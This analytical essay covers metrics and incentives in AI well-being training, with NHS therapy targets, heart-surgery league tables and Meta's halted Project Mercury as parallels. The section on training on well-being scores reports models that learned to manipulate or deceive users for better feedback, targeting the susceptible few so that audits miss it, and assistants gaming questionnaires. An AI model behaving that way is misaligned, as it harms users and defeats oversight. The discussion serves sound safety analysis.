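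Anthropic studied users' opinions of such conversations in a separate set that people had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than usual. Positive ratings were less common than usual when the user seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or sent messages it had drafted. Some who had sent the messages regretted it at once, and one wrote "I should have listened to my intuition." But people who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably.

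This is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix ratings by asking for them later. The man who regrets his message would give a lower rating later, but a man who wrongly believes that his colleagues are plotting against him would still be grateful to the assistant that agreed. The evidence is limited because people choose which conversations to rate, and a transcript cannot confirm that anyone came to harm. Still, it suggests that training on approval will sometimes reward the most worrying conversations.

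### Recovery targets in the NHS

Therapists have worked with outcome targets for much longer. England's NHS Talking Therapies aims for half of its patients to recover, meaning they finish treatment below its thresholds for both depression and anxiety. NHS England's *Paying for quality and outcomes* (2018) states that services' funding had to depend partly on outcomes from April 2018.

*Incentives in Healthcare Systems* (Wheeler et al., 2023) examined what such a target encourages. It compared recovery with reliable improvement in the records of 7,064 patients treated at one English service between 2009 and 2012, before the payment rules. Reliable improvement meant improving by at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and 5 on the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire.

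| Depression at the start | Recovered | Reliably improved |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 61.5% | 21.1% |
| Moderate | 48.6% | 34.4% |
| Moderately severe | 35.3% | 41.1% |
| Severe | 22.9% | 40.6% |

Patients with mild depression are more likely to recover, while those with severe depression are more likely to show reliable improvement. On the PHQ-9, someone who starts at 10 needs to improve by only one point to get below the threshold, while someone who starts at 21 needs to improve by 12. If a service treats equal numbers of people with mild and severe depression, about 42% will recover at the rates in the table. If it then replaces half of its severe patients with mild ones, its recovery rate rises to 52% and it meets the national target, although its therapists are no better than before. Its rate of reliable improvement falls from 31% to 26%.

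Under the 2018 rules, a service earned money for a patient's clinical outcome only if she had reliably improved, and earned the full amount only if she had also recovered. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that this gives services a reason to prefer severely ill patients. The programme was not set up mainly for those patients, though preferring them might be good because they need help most. Some of their improvement is probably regression to the mean, so a service could earn money for changes that would have happened anyway. Adjusting for how ill patients are at the start would remove much of the incentive to choose among them.

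None of this shows that services choose their patients to raise their scores. Wheeler and colleagues point out that nobody would have to do it deliberately, because a service could drift by trial and error towards the patients who bring success. PoliticsHome's *Falling Mental Health Waiting Lists "Skewed" By Drop-Outs* reports a different accusation from therapists, who say that NHS England's figures are misleading because hundreds of thousands of people drop out of treatment without any follow-up.

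The official formula allows this. According to NHS England, 50,951 people finished a course of treatment in December 2025. It excluded 2,381 who were not above the threshold at the start, and 23,613 of the remaining 48,570 had recovered, or 48.6%. A course counts as finished if the patient attended at least two sessions, so the calculation omits anyone who leaves after one. If 20 in every 100 people left after one session without recovering, the recovery rate among everyone who started would be 39%.

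On the other hand, the national results give some reason to doubt that the programme can produce whatever figure it wants. In December 2025, the recovery rate was just below its 50% target, and the reliable improvement rate was 66.5%, just below its 67% target. Nuffield Trust's *NHS Talking Therapies (IAPT) programme* gives a recovery rate of 49.9% for 2022/23. Patients fill in the questionnaires themselves at every session, which makes it harder for a therapist to pick a flattering final score. However, mild gaming could also produce an average close to the target. A more precise test would be to check whether suspiciously many patients finish with exactly 9 on the PHQ-9, the highest score that counts as recovered.

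An average can also meet its target while some patients do badly. Nuffield Trust notes that the 49.9% hides differences in recovery between richer and poorer areas.

### Death rates in heart surgery

Medicine has many stories about targets. Wheeler and colleagues mention hospitals that took the wheels off trolleys so the trolleys would count as beds. Researchers have measured the effects of a target much more carefully in heart surgery. Around 1990, New York began to publish death rates after bypass operations, first for hospitals and then for surgeons, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Pennsylvania soon followed. New York's adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992.

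In 2003, David Dranove and colleagues compared elderly patients in the two states with those in the rest of the country, before and after the death rates were published. They found that surgeons had shifted towards healthier patients. Overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, particularly among those who were sickest to begin with. This could not show up in the published death rates because they leave out patients whom surgeons turn away.

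Hospitals could also influence the adjustment for illness through the diagnoses they recorded. In 1995, Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld reported that the recorded share of New York bypass patients with chronic lung disease had more than doubled within a few years. Some hospitals may have begun to keep better records, but the extra diagnoses also made the same death rate look more favorable.

Not everyone agrees that the policy did harm. In 1998, Eric Peterson and colleagues found that elderly New Yorkers had become less likely to leave the state for the operation, which we would not expect if local surgeons were refusing many of them. Dranove's comparison is more informative about harm because it includes patients who never had surgery, but it covers only the first few years.

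### Training on well-being scores

Mitchell and colleagues propose using long-term measures in training, either as a reward or as a constraint. A constraint is a limit that the model has to respect while it learns to do something else. One way to write it is

$$R = h - \lambda\,\max(0,\; D - c)$$

Here $R$ is the total reward, $h$ is the helpfulness of the assistant's answers, $D$ is the measured harm (such as an increase in loneliness), $c$ is the limit, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. While $D$ is below $c$, there is no penalty, so the model gains nothing by making the loneliness score look even better, whereas with a plain reward it always would. A constraint therefore creates less Goodhart pressure, but only if the model stays comfortably within the limit. A model that keeps crossing the limit gains as much from a distorted score as it would with a plain reward.

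Either method would have very little information to work with. If two equally common versions of an assistant differ by $d = 0.02$ in their effect on loneliness, the version a person uses explains only $d^2/4$, or one ten-thousandth, of the variation in loneliness scores. A score taken after three months also can't show which of 200 conversations made the difference. A developer would probably have to train a second model to predict later well-being from each conversation, and use its predictions as the reward. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which software checks what users write for psychological signs and turns them into feedback. The assistant would then learn to produce conversations that the second model scores highly, whether or not they help people.

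Even with a real questionnaire, the assistant could learn to change people's answers without improving their lives. Suppose that encouraging users to join a club lowers their loneliness by 0.05 standard deviations, while telling them how much progress they have made lowers their reported loneliness by 0.10 but changes nothing in their lives. Training on the questionnaire would favour telling users about their progress. This could happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever behaviour tends to come before a good score.

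Experiments with simulated users suggest that this worry is realistic. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from other language models playing users. The trained models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users into giving better feedback. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while treating everyone else properly. Real people may be harder to fool, and the feedback was immediate, unlike a loneliness score collected three months later. Still, checking such training by reading a random sample of conversations could miss the manipulation, since 98% of them could look fine.

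But a developer that ignores outcomes still has targets. Its staff will keep comparing versions by ratings and usage, because those figures arrive every day. Both are worse measures of how users' lives are going than an imperfect questionnaire. People spent more time with the Limbic app than with a workbook, but their symptoms did not improve more. Users also liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

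This is a good argument for measuring outcomes and for cancelling a release when they are bad, but a weaker one for training on them. A developer can instead train the model on correct answers and expert judgements of its replies, then run outcome trials on a few finished versions. Flaws in a questionnaire can distort a choice among twenty versions, but they can distort training far more, because training makes thousands of small adjustments in whatever direction raises the score.

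### Testing the safeguards

A guardrail measure can stop or reverse a change, but nobody is rewarded for improving the score. A company could reward a team for more useful answers and cancel a release if loneliness rises above a limit. The team would not have much reason to push the loneliness score further below the limit, but if its release were at risk, it would still want the release to look harmless.

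The choice of guardrail metric matters a great deal. Six American school districts are suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google over harm to pupils. Their court brief, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), describes an internal TikTok report on a screen-time tool for minors. The report listed "Stay Duration", the time people spend in the app, as a guardrail metric and noted no statistically significant change in it. The guardrail was there to prevent a drop in usage, even though the tool was meant to help people limit their usage. Separately, a former Meta data scientist told a jury in Oakland that the company had rejected a proposal to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default because of its effect on core metrics (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*).

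Guardrails also need careful statistics. If a company watches twelve independent measures and stops a release whenever one of them gets significantly worse, a harmless version has a 46% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. Staff would soon learn to explain alarms away. A company can also make the opposite mistake and treat "no significant change" as proof of safety, when a small trial would miss most harms. A better rule is to release a version only if the confidence interval excludes any harm above a stated limit. With a limit of 0.02 standard deviations and no baseline scores, the company would need about 39,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of being able to release a harmless version.

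Another safeguard is to withhold one measure from the training team. The team might see the loneliness questionnaire while a separate group tracks how often people meet their friends. If loneliness scores fall but people don't meet their friends more often, the assistant may only have changed how they answer the questionnaire. This safeguard is worthwhile because, in the therapy trials, the average effect of feedback was less than half as large when researchers added a measure separate from the therapist's questionnaire.

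However, a hidden measure gives less protection the more often it is used. Suppose it catches a harmful version 80% of the time. If the team submits ten harmful versions, there is an 89% chance that at least one will pass, even if nobody on the team has seen a score. The separate group should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a second trial with new users before a release.

Rotating instruments means changing the questionnaire from time to time, so that an assistant can't learn to influence the answers to particular questions. This should work against narrow tricks, such as discussing companionship the day before a survey that asks about it. It would do little against an assistant that has taught people to call themselves less lonely, because they would say so on any questionnaire. Scores from before and after a change also can't be compared directly unless some people answer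 both questionnaires. Versions of the assistant can still be compared with each other, as long as everyone in the trial switches questionnaires at once.

Independent assessors could interview users without knowing which version of the assistant they had. An interviewer can ask what someone did last weekend, and the answer is harder to distort than a "rarely" ticked on a questionnaire. But if an assistant has changed how a woman thinks about her friendships, that change will affect what she tells an interviewer too. Interviews are also expensive. Interviewing 1,000 people per group would reliably detect only differences of about 0.125 standard deviations or more, so interviews are better for checking whether a large questionnaire study has gone wrong than for replacing it. If the company chooses and pays the assessors, they also have a reason to report favorable results.

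### Results a company would rather not have

All these safeguards assume that the company will finish an unwelcome study and tell someone about it. Meta stopped one such study, and most of what the public knows about it comes from the school districts' brief. In late 2019, Meta, then called Facebook, designed a deactivation experiment under the codename Project Mercury. Participants would give up Facebook and Instagram for a month. Meta's researchers would work with the research company Nielsen to combine surveys, records from the apps and data on how people used their phones.

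In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. According to the brief, Meta then halted the project, saying that news coverage of the company had biased people's answers, and never published the results. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, questioned whether media coverage could explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that if bad results leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies that withheld their research on cigarettes.

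Meta disputes this account. According to Fast Company, its communications director, Andy Stone, said that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, and that this shows nothing about the effect of using the platform. He also said that the researchers had designed the study to overcome such expectations and stopped it because the pilot failed to do so, according to Legal Reader. McGraw Hill's *Lawsuit Alleges Social Media Giants Buried Their Own Research* (2026) reports that spokespeople for Meta, TikTok and Snap said the filing misrepresents their platforms and safety efforts.

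Stone's scientific point is reasonable, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so, and their expectations may affect the results. The trial in which people gave up ChatGPT has the same problem. This is a reason to interpret the results cautiously, but it doesn't justify withholding them. Some people may also have believed that Facebook was bad for them because they had noticed its effects. We can't tell from the brief why Meta stopped, since lawyers chose which documents to quote. But it shows how easily a company can find a respectable reason to drop an unwelcome study, since almost every study of users has flaws. If the company would have continued after a favorable pilot with the same flaws, it is selecting its results, even if its objection is valid.

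A company can also publish a study in a way that hides its worst findings. The brief describes a 2018 survey of 20,000 American Facebook users that found severe "problematic use" among 3.1% and a mild form among 55%. Meta's internal definition required that users lack control over their Facebook use or feel guilty about it, and that it also harm their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. In published research, the company gave 3.1% as an upper bound on the share of users with problematic use. A strict definition is defensible, but a reader who saw only the published figure would not have known about the 55% with the mild form.

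Publicity can make companies more cautious about research. In August 2026 a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research because others would misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. Several states took Meta to trial that month over young people's use of its platforms. Meta called their claims limited and unsubstantiated, OPB's *Meta heads to court in a landmark trial* (2026) reports. Executives at an AI company who follow these cases might conclude that it is safest not to start such research.

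Drug companies face the same temptation, and US law requires them to register most trials of their products before or soon after they begin and to post the results later. An AI developer could voluntarily publish a study's measures, number of participants and planned analysis in advance, and give an outside university the data and the right to publish. The developer could still decide not to start a study, but it could no longer hide one after seeing the pilot results.
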